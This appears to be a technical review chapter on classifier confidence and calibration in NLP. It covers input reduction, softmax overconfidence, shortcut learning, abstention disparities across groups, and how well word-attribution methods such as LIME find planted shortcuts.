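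CSR does not measure ranking, since a constant calibrated score gets a perfect 1, so it should be reported with the AUROC. It is also very sensitive to single cases. One error at a confidence of 0.9999 among 1,000 texts adds 10 to the ratio but can add at most 0.001 to ECE. This sensitivity is useful if the error is real, but a single mislabelled text can make a sound classifier look dangerous, so the most confident errors are worth rereading before anyone relies on the figure.

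## Confident predictions after most of the text is deleted

Good calibration on an ordinary test set doesn't show how confident a classifier will be on a text with too little information to support any answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) produced such texts by input reduction, which deletes words from an ordinary text for as long as the prediction stays the same. This often left only one or two words and lowered the classifier's confidence only a little.

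### From seven words to one

One example comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for the same task as MNLI. Each pair is labeled entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction or neutral. In this example, the premise (the first sentence) is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", and the hypothesis (the second) is "Two man is dancing on the street". The classifier, a recurrent network, correctly predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.977.

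Input reduction keeps the premise and shortens the hypothesis:

1. It gives each of the seven words an importance, which is the fall in confidence when that word alone is missing. In symbols, word $i$ has importance $f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$, where $y$ is the predicted label and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word.
2. It deletes the least important word and checks that the classifier still predicts contradiction.
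3. It recalculates the importance of the remaining words and deletes again, stopping when a further deletion would change the prediction.

To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the network's gradients, which selected the same words as the exact calculation. They also widened the search to find the shortest possible result. With seven words left, the search tried deleting each of the four least important words. With six left, it tried the three least important, and with five, the two least important. From four words down, it deleted only the least important word.

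After six deletions, only the word "dancing" was left in the hypothesis, and the classifier still predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.706. The deleted words included "Two man", which had made the hypothesis a contradiction. "Dancing" also appears in the premise, so if it supports any label, it supports entailment. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have rejected this fragment, but 0.706 is still far above the 0.33 that each class would get from an even split.

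On average, SNLI hypotheses shrank from 7.5 words to 1.5, questions in the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD from 11.5 to 2.3, and questions about images from 6.2 to 2.3. Confidence fell slightly on SNLI and SQuAD and rose on the image questions. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the classifier reads a single text.

In one SQuAD example, the question asks where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The accompanying paragraph gives a different practice ground for each of the two teams. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable because it no longer named a team. The model still gave the Broncos' ground, and its confidence in where the answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92. Its confidence was still 0.93 when the question read "Where did practice Super ?", and fell to 0.40 only after the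 next deletion.

These figures come from a search that favours high confidence, because the least important word is defined as the one whose removal leaves confidence highest. They show that ordinary texts contain fragments that get confident predictions, but not how confident a classifier is on a typical fragment.

### What people made of the fragments

For each task, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the original versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another.

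| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Image questions | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The drop is large for SQuAD, entailment and the image questions. On neutral pairs it is under three points, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer to a hypothesis that makes no sense. People still recognised 61% of the contradictions, and some of the shortened hypotheses contain evidence. One hypothesis about a man in a blue shirt shrank to "blue", while the premise described a black shirt.

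Workers also chose between each reduced text and a random selection of the same number of words from the original. They split about evenly on most tasks but preferred the reduced text for 62% of the image questions.

### Why the confidence stays high

The softmax function compares the classes with one another and has no option for "no evidence". Adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

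$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The customer message with logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 had a confidence of 0.79. A message with logits −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0 has the same confidence, even if its low logits mean that the message matched none of the classes well.

A classifier also gives an empty text a confidence score. Suppose a simple classifier scores each class by adding a number for each word to a starting value, which is 1.5 for "complaint" and 0 for the other two classes because most training messages were complaints. It labels an empty message "complaint" with a confidence of 0.69. That may be a fair estimate of how common complaints are, but the user can't distinguish it from a 0.69 based on what a customer wrote.

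Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because every training example has a label and the loss never rewards equal probabilities on a fragment. Feng and colleagues also tested whether training for too long caused the confidence. They repeated the reduction with versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the data, and the early versions gave similar results.

The logits retain some of the information that softmax discards. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compared an easy image that a network classified with a confidence of 1.0 and an image that it misclassified with a confidence of 0.998. They calculated $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which, unlike softmax, changes when all the logits rise or fall together, and got 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the misclassified one. The standard training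 loss doesn't directly control this quantity, so its usefulness on text needs to be tested separately.

### Confidence far from the training data

One family of networks gives high confidence on unfamiliar inputs because of its architecture. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from linear steps and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

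Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the probability of that class approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.4\alpha - 0.1$ between the logits, the confidence is 0.57 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.98 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99999 at $\alpha = 30$. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because a temperature of 2 halves the gap and doubling the input roughly restores it.

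The theorem holds for almost every starting input if inputs can grow without limit and no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider the second condition very weak. They tested the theorem on random noise images with a network trained on photographs from ten classes. The median factor by which an image had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. Training to lower the network's confidence on noise raised the median to 45.3 but didn't remove the effect.

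The second condition fails for text. Each word corresponds to a fixed list of numbers, so nobody can submit a sentence with its numbers multiplied by 30. Models such as BERT also include operations that are not piecewise linear. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why "dancing" got a confidence of 0.706, but it does show that a network can be very confident far from its training data even when the data and training procedure have no faults.

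Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored training examples and give more distant examples less influence. When an input is far from all the examples, the network gives every class nearly the same probability.

### Later models

Feng and colleagues' text models predate BERT. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the reduction with two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet. SQuAD questions still shrank to an average of 2.3 words with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet, and in 40% of cases no words were left. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

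Longpre and colleagues doubt that poor calibration is the cause. Earlier research had found pretrained models better calibrated, yet the fragments from these models were just as short. They also tested fragments from one dataset on models trained on another, and the fragments closed 47% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Some of the remaining words may therefore carry useful information that people don't recognise.

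In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) removed the least important half of the words and gave the rest to RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 69% of MNLI pairs and 83% of film-review sentences. Gupta et al. also shuffled, sorted, repeated and replaced words, making nine kinds of damage in all. Average confidence on the damaged texts was 95% for MNLI and 99% for the reviews.

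No one appears to have published a rerun of input reduction on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest study is *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), which gave shortened questions to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its filter first removed words such as "the" and "of", then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, then the verbs, and finally all but the first 15 remaining words or symbols. Accuracy collapsed at the strictest levels. But the filter followed a fixed rule instead of searching for words that the model could do without, and the study did not measure confidence, so the models may still have been confident in their wrong answers.

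*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) searches prompts that contain worked examples for text that can be deleted without changing the output. For Llama-3.3-70B, 86% of the characters could be deleted on average. This may only mean that the prompts were repetitive, since a model doesn't need every example to perform a task.

### Training a classifier to be uncertain

Feng and colleagues' remedy was to train the models further on the fragments. The new objective rewards correct labels on complete texts $x$ and high entropy on reduced texts $\tilde{x}$:

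$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

Entropy, $H$, is highest when all classes have equal probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed, going from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and staying at 85.7% on SNLI. When Feng and colleagues ran the reduction again, it stopped earlier, leaving 5.0 words instead of 2.3 on SQuAD and 2.2 instead of 1.5 on SNLI. The dancing hypothesis now shrank to "two man dancing", which keeps the evidence for a contradiction. Human accuracy on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 32% to 52%. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement.

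Longpre and colleagues applied a simplified version of this training to BERT with six question-answering datasets. The F1 score fell by an average of 0.2 points on data like the training set and 2.7 points on other datasets, though the effect varied widely. If some fragments carry useful information, training a model to disregard them could lower its scores in this way.

Gupta and colleagues compared entropy training with a more direct solution, adding an "invalid" class. They also tested leaving the classifier unmodified and rejecting texts on which its temperature-scaled confidence fell below a threshold. The unmodified classifier's accuracy was 87.3% on MNLI and 94.0% on the film reviews.

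| Method | MNLI accuracy | Damaged MNLI texts caught | Review accuracy | Damaged reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 83.4% | 58% | 90.4% | 36% |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.1% | 89% | 92.7% | 95% |
| Extra "invalid" class | 85.4% | 97% | 92.8% | 96% |

The threshold alone missed nearly two thirds of the damaged reviews, even after temperature scaling. The extra class lets the classifier choose none of the original classes, which softmax over those classes alone doesn't allow, but it lowers accuracy by one or two points on these datasets. The classifiers were trained on the same kinds of damage that the test contained, so other kinds of nonsense may be harder to detect.

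### Attributions based on changes in confidence

Many word attributions measure how much the confidence changes when words are missing, so faults in the confidence also affect the attributions. Suppose "superb" and "delightful" each add 5 to the gap between a review's positive and negative logits, and no other word matters. The confidence is 0.99995 with both words, 0.993 with one and 0.5 with neither. Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, gives each an importance of only 0.007, although the prediction depends entirely on the two together. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect their joint effect, but it depends on the classifier's confidence on fragments of the review.

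Attributions can also change abruptly. In another SQuAD question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after Feng and colleagues deleted "QuickBooks", which had been the least important.

A surprising attribution may still be accurate. The low importance of "Broncos" correctly reflects that the model could make its prediction without the team's name. A reader who knows that the answer depends on the team can take the low importance as a warning, whereas the confidence of 0.90 gives no sign of a problem.

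In *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) replaced softmax confidence with a measure called conformity. They stored the network's internal representations of all the training texts. For each new text, they found the 75 most similar training examples at each layer and calculated the share that belonged to the predicted class. They measured a word's importance by how much conformity fell when that word was removed.

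Predicting from the neighbours barely affected accuracy. Across two networks and five datasets, the largest loss was 0.4 points, and on SNLI accuracy went from 81.2% to 81.0%. The explanations became more selective. In film-review sentences averaging 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.7 words, compared with 5.8 for confidence. Wallace and colleagues also put "terribly" before a word of praise, as in "terribly impressive", in 66 positive examples. Confidence-based leave-one-out ranked "terribly" as the most negative or second most negative word on average, while conformity ranked it around eighth. Temperature scaling gave no comparable improvement. Conformity still sometimes highlights nothing when a review expresses the same opinion in several ways.

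Conformity doesn't fully solve the problem of missing evidence. Every text has 75 nearest neighbours, however distant, so a meaningless fragment gets full conformity if all 75 belong to one class. Wallace and colleagues also did not test whether conformity is better than softmax confidence at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

Their clearest evidence that the new attributions are useful comes from SNLI, where earlier studies had listed shortcut words, such as "no" for contradiction. When "no" occurred, its average importance rank was between second and third by conformity, but between fifth and sixth by confidence.

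## Calibrated classifiers that rely on shortcuts

Suppose 95% of the training reviews that name a certain film director are positive. A sentiment classifier learns to label every review containing the name positive, with a confidence of 0.95. On new reviews from the same site, 95% of those labels are correct, so the confidence is calibrated. If the developers then use the classifier on another site, where only half of the reviews naming the director are positive, its confidence is still 0.95 but half of those labels are wrong.

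With a loss of 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, Chow's threshold is 0.9, so a user answers on both sites. The average loss from answering is 0.5 per review on the first site and 5 on the second.

While the shortcut holds, no confidence threshold can reveal that the classifier relies on it. On the first site, a threshold of 0.9 accepts the prediction for every review that names the director, and a threshold of 0.96 rejects them all. The accepted predictions are right exactly as often as their scores imply. A classifier that based its predictions on the meaning of the reviews and was right 95% of the time could have the same calibration curve.

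Some software returns a confidence score alongside the probabilities, but the score may not help detect shortcuts. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven language models that give a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. The models' confidence score was a fixed rescaling of the top probability, so it could not reveal a shortcut that the top probability did not.

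### Why training settles on 0.95

If the classifier uses only the name, it has to give all these reviews the same probability $p$ of being positive. The average training loss on them is then

$$-0.95\log p - 0.05\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.95$. Training therefore rewards the classifier for matching the share of positive reviews in the group that contains the shortcut.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes the same effect in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. On a test set in which the drain was no longer correlated with the disease, one classifier's risk scores were too high for patients with a drain and too low for those without.

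A classifier could achieve a lower loss by also using the rest of the review, so training still provides some incentive to learn more than the name. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why this incentive may be too weak. Once a classifier uses the shortcut to fit most examples confidently, the loss on them flattens and they contribute little to further learning. The classifier then overfits the few examples on which the shortcut fails. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, likewise found that language models learn shortcut words very early in training.

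### Checking calibration on several sites

Labelled reviews from the second site would reveal the fault only if the developers checked each site separately. A classifier trained on equal numbers of these reviews from both sites would learn to predict 0.725, the overall share of positives. Its ECE would be 0 on the pooled reviews and 0.225 on each site.

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) test for unstable cues by checking whether, among cases with the same score, the share of positive cases is the same at every site. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to an illness rate of 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be using something whose relation to the illness varies between hospitals.

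For a linear classifier with normally distributed features, they prove that passing can rule out shortcuts altogether. If $d$ features have an unstable relation to the label, a classifier that is calibrated on more than $2d$ sufficiently varied sites must give all of them zero weight. With 50 unstable features, this would require more than 100 sites. The sites also have to differ in the right way, since two sites on which the director is equally popular would not show whether the classifier relies on the director.

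### The reliability paradox

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) report that fine-tuned language models with better calibration rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART on eight classification tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The tasks were classifying film-review sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA), question types (TREC), news topics (AG News), and emotion, hate, irony and sentiment in tweets.

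They looked for shortcuts with a method from Du and colleagues, which compares the words that go with a label in the data with the words that influence the model:

1. For each word $w$ and label $y$, they calculated local mutual information (LMI), which is high when the word is common and occurs disproportionately often with the label:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

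2. They took the top 5% of words for each label as possible shortcuts.
3. They measured each word's influence on a prediction with integrated gradients. This method starts from a blank input $x^0$, in which every word vector is zero, and moves in $m$ small steps to the real text $x$. It adds up how strongly the output $f_y$ responds to each input number $x_i$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x^0_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_y\bigl(x^0+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

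4. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if its three most influential words were also among the top LMI words for the predicted label.

$P_{sc}$ is the share of shortcut-cued predictions. Dividing the F1 score by $P_{sc}$ gives a trade-off score, $T_{sc}$, which is meant to be high when a model performs well with few shortcuts.

LMI is biased towards common words. Suppose a collection has 100,000 words, half of them in positive reviews. The director's name occurs 100 times, 95 of them in positive reviews, and "and" occurs 3,000 times, 1,800 of them in positive reviews. With natural logarithms, the LMI is 0.0006 for the name and 0.0033 for "and", although the name is a much stronger clue. Du and colleagues found that the top LMI words were typically function words, negations, punctuation and numbers.

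The table gives the range across the five models for each task. The last column is the correlation between $P_{sc}$ and ECE, calculated here from the published figures. The correlation should be negative if the paradox holds.

| Task | Shortcut-cued predictions | ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 | −0.74 |
| SST-2 | 84–89% | 0.44–0.47 | −0.42 |
| Tweet sentiment | 73–85% | 0.02–0.09 | −0.31 |
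| Tweet irony | 72–86% | 0.14–0.35 | 0.21 |
| Tweet emotion | 68–79% | 0.03–0.11 | 0.24 |
| Tweet hate | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 | 0.32 |
| TREC | 85–97% | 0.02–0.39 | 0.40 |
| AG News | 92–97% | 0.01 | none |

Three correlations are negative and four are positive. With five models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. Bihani and Rayz report no correlation coefficient or significance test.

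The main evidence for the claim is that $T_{sc}$ was lower for better-calibrated models. But a low $T_{sc}$ can also mean that a model is inaccurate. On tweet irony, BERT and RoBERTa had the lowest ECE and the lowest $T_{sc}$. Their F1 scores, calculated by multiplying $T_{sc}$ by $P_{sc}$, were only about 39% and 34%, compared with 58–65% for the other three models.

The calibration figures for SST-2 are also hard to explain. The models' F1 scores were between 90% and 95%. With two classes, the top confidence is at least 0.5, so a classifier this accurate could have an ECE of 0.45 only if its confidence was close to 0.5 for nearly all its answers. The calculation may have used the probability of "positive" even when the model predicted "negative", which would give a confident, accurate classifier an ECE of nearly 0.5.

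$P_{sc}$ also counts some sound reasons as shortcuts. In "This is awesome!", Bihani and Rayz list both the exclamation mark and "awesome" as shortcuts, though they consider "awesome" more generalisable. They separated predictions that use at least one content word from those that use only function words and punctuation, and found more of the second kind on the hate and irony tasks. On AG News, words such as "President" and "Minister" pointed to world news. Such clues are reasonable but can mislead, as when one model labelled a story about diplomatic relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news.

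The correlation between good calibration and shortcut use covers only a few models and changes sign from task to task, so it is weak evidence for a general link. The AG News results do support the narrower claim that a classifier can have a very low ECE while relying heavily on words that merely correlate with a label. The director example shows why this is possible.

### Language models after fine-tuning and unlearning

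Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, looked for the same combination in a generative model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used a four-choice version of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. After fine-tuning the model on all the authors, they applied four methods of machine unlearning, which are meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training on the data to be forgotten. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model without the authors to be forgotten.

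These are the results on the remaining 90% of the data when the model had to forget 10%:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Shortcut-cued predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.6% | 0.516 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on everything | 69.4% | 0.039 | 85% |
| Fine-tuned without the forgotten authors | 63.9% | 0.038 | 90% |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 0.209 | 92.5% |
| Gradient difference | 47.6% | 0.133 | 92.5% |
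| Negative preference optimization | 52.7% | 0.101 | 92.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 48.3% | 0.052 | 92.5% |

Fine-tuning cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to about 0.04, while the share of predictions cued by shortcuts rose from 80% to 85%. Direct preference optimization then raised that share to 92.5% and kept the ECE near 0.05, though accuracy fell by 21 points. In one answer from this model, the shortcut words were "does" and "about", not the author's name.

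The shortcut figure was already 80% before the model had seen TOFU, so most of it can't reflect cues learned from that dataset. Shukla and Modi counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if any of its ten most influential words was in the top LMI set. If one word in five belonged to that set, ten words picked at random would include at least one word from it 89% of the time. The answer choices were also in random order, so a word like "does" should be a poor predictor of whether the correct letter is A or D.

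For these reasons Shukla and Modi treat the figure as a comparative measure and rely on its rise, but the rise is small. All the published shares are multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a sample of 40 predictions. In a sample of that size, the increase from 80% to 85% would be two predictions. The share also rose in the copy that never saw the forgotten authors, so unlearning methods are not the only possible cause. When the model had to forget only 1% of the authors, the share on questions about those authors fell from 87.5% to 82.5%. Shukla and Modi acknowledge that they used one model and did not test it on data from other sources.

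### Experiments that control the shortcut

Experiments in which the researcher adds a shortcut provide stronger evidence that a model relies on it. According to *UNMASK* (2026), a model may use only some of the correlations in its training data, so researchers who find a correlation must then run a causal test of whether the model relies on it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted a capitalisation cue in SST-2. Without the cue, Llama 3.2 1B classified 93.2% of clean test sentences correctly. When the cue matched the label in 99% of the training examples, its accuracy on clean sentences fell to 49.0%, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Because Singh controlled how often the cue matched the label, the comparison shows that the cue caused the loss.

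### Abstention can leave some groups behind

A shortcut can also cause errors when the classifier stays on the first site. There, the classifier assigns the wrong label, with a confidence of 0.95, to every negative review that names the director. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.9, it still makes all of these errors, although it may avoid many others and its average accuracy may rise.

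Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this problem on five datasets, two of which were text. They divided each dataset into groups by true label and whether the shortcut was present, then fine-tuned BERT on the text datasets without giving it the group labels.

In MNLI, the shortcut was a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), which often appears in pairs labeled as contradictions. The worst group tended to be neutral pairs with one of these words. When BERT answered only the half of all pairs on which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Abstaining on the rest therefore cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the second-worst.

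The other text dataset, CivilComments, contains comments on online articles, which the classifier labels as toxic or non-toxic. Comments that mention a Christian identity are less often toxic, so a classifier may label the toxic ones as non-toxic. Toxic comments that mention a Christian identity make up only 2,446 of the 269,038 training examples. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results on all five datasets.

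To explain when abstention helps a group, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin. With two classes and a softmax confidence of $p$, its size is $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of a group's margins up to $\tau$, the accuracy on the texts answered at threshold $\tau$ is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

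They assume that a group's margins have a symmetric distribution and that $\log F$ is concave at or below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. They prove that raising the threshold then never lowers the group's accuracy if it is at least 50% without abstention, and never raises it if it starts below 50%. Accuracy doesn't improve in the second case because the classifier tends to be more confident in its errors on the group than in its correct answers.

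Suppose a shortcut works for 90% of texts and fails for the other 10%. The margins in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1.5 where the shortcut works and −0.25 where it fails. A margin threshold of 1 corresponds to a softmax confidence of 0.88.

| | All answered | Threshold 0.88 | Coverage at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works | 93% | 99% | 70% |
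| Shortcut fails | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All texts | 88% | 96% | 66% |

A developer who looks only at the last row sees a successful abstention rule.

Starting above 50% does not guarantee an equal benefit. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that makes the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions at every threshold, but chooses them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. For groups that start above 50%, matching the reference at every threshold requires

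$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1-A_{\text{others}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{worst}}(0)}$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of margins at zero. In other words, the first abstentions must remove at least as large a share of the worst group's errors as of everyone else's. If the error rates are 35% and 10%, the worst group needs at least 3.5 times the density of barely confident predictions. Confident errors caused by a shortcut make that unlikely.

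### Corrections that require knowing the shortcut

Jones and colleagues had more success with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Abstention then generally improved accuracy in every group. Two MNLI groups were exceptions at low coverage, but Jones and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 most confident examples from these groups were mislabelled in the dataset. Group DRO requires training data that marks which examples contain the shortcut.

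Kina and Petersen instead correct the scores afterwards. Suppose a share $a$ of the training cases in a group are positive, and $b$ is the share to assume for every group. In terms of odds, the correction turns a score $r$ into a new score $s$ for which

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5$, a review that gets 0.95 because of the director's name falls to 0.5. A score of 0.70 falls to 0.11, because a review that names the director and still gets only 0.70 must contain evidence of a negative opinion.

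Kina and Petersen's version of this correction raised the AUROC for detecting the disease from 0.23 to 0.73 on X-rays where the presence of a drain pointed to the wrong answer. On X-rays where it pointed to the right answer, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The classifier had therefore learned something about the disease itself, but had relied more on the shortcut. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

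*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes editing the shortcut in each new text and combining the predictions. For the film reviews, a user would replace the director's name with several others and average the scores. The method doesn't need labelled training data, and its basic form doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the user must already know which shortcut to edit.

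## Whether word attributions reveal a classifier's shortcuts

The corrections that work against a shortcut require knowing what the shortcut is. Word attributions are an obvious way to find out. If a classifier labels reviews by the director's name, the name should appear near the top of the list of influential words. This is how LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on header words. But one success doesn't show how often attributions include a real shortcut, or how often they point to a word the classifier doesn't rely on.

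### LIME's trust simulation

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME with simulated users. They trained classifiers to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using 1,600 reviews of each kind for training and 400 for testing. The simulation worked as follows:

1. They picked 25% of the features at random and declared them untrustworthy.
2. They removed those features from each test review and ran the classifier again. If the label changed, the original prediction counted as untrustworthy.
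3. The simulated user received an explanation of up to ten words and knew which ones were untrustworthy. With LIME, the user mistrusted the prediction if LIME's linear model changed its label once those words were gone.

"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with three other explainers. Parzen approximates the whole classifier with a smoother model and picks the words with the largest gradients. Greedy removes the most influential words one by one until the label changes, and Random picks words at random. The table gives each explainer's F1 score, in per cent, for recognising trustworthy predictions, averaged over 100 runs.

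| Reviews and classifier | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
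| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME did best in every row, but the comparison with Random and Greedy favors it. Those two methods don't estimate how much each word contributed, so the simulated user mistrusted any prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy word. Ten random words are all trustworthy only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$), so with Random the user mistrusted nearly every prediction. The comparison with Parzen is fairer, and there LIME led by 2 to 13 points.

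The table also has no baseline for a user who trusts every prediction. If a share $p$ of the predictions is trustworthy, that user's F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$, which is 95% when $p$ is 0.9.

Confidence was not a baseline either, although it would probably have done fairly well. Suppose the untrustworthy words add 0.6 to the gap between the two logits. Removing them reverses a prediction with a gap of 0.5 but not one with a gap of 4. The confidences are 0.62 and 0.98, so a confidence threshold would separate the two predictions without any explanation.

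The simulation measures whether predictions have sound reasons without using the true labels, so a wrong prediction counts as trustworthy if it stays the same when the words marked as bad are removed. The simulated user knows from the start which words are bad, so the high scores show that LIME accurately reports the influence of known bad words, but not that anyone would have discovered those words.

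Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users choosing between two classifiers. They added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other, but only in the training and validation data. They then found pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five points apart. Simulated users picked the better forest more often with LIME than with Greedy, and only slightly more often than chance with Parzen. Validation accuracy could not have identified the better forest, so the explanations did add information. However, these users also recognised every artificial feature immediately.

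The original newsgroup classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism. A version trained after many header words and names were removed was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts and were good at choosing the cleaned version as the better one, even though the original had higher held-out accuracy. They could recognise the irrelevant words without being given a list.

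### Planted shortcuts in text

To find out whether an attribution method ranks a real shortcut highly, researchers need a classifier whose shortcut they know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made such classifiers by adding invented words to three datasets: SST-2, the longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

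- a single word that determines the label;
- a word that determines the label only if a second word is also present;
- a pair of words whose order determines the label.

The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the LSTM and BERT models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so only the planted words could explain the difference. On the unmodified test sets, the planted shortcut lowered the models' accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 points, too small a drop to arouse suspicion in an ordinary accuracy test.

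Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the $k$ shortcut words were among the $k$ highest-ranked words:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap S(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts and $S(x)$ contains the planted words in text $x$. The table shows the published precision averaged over the three datasets.

| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
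|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
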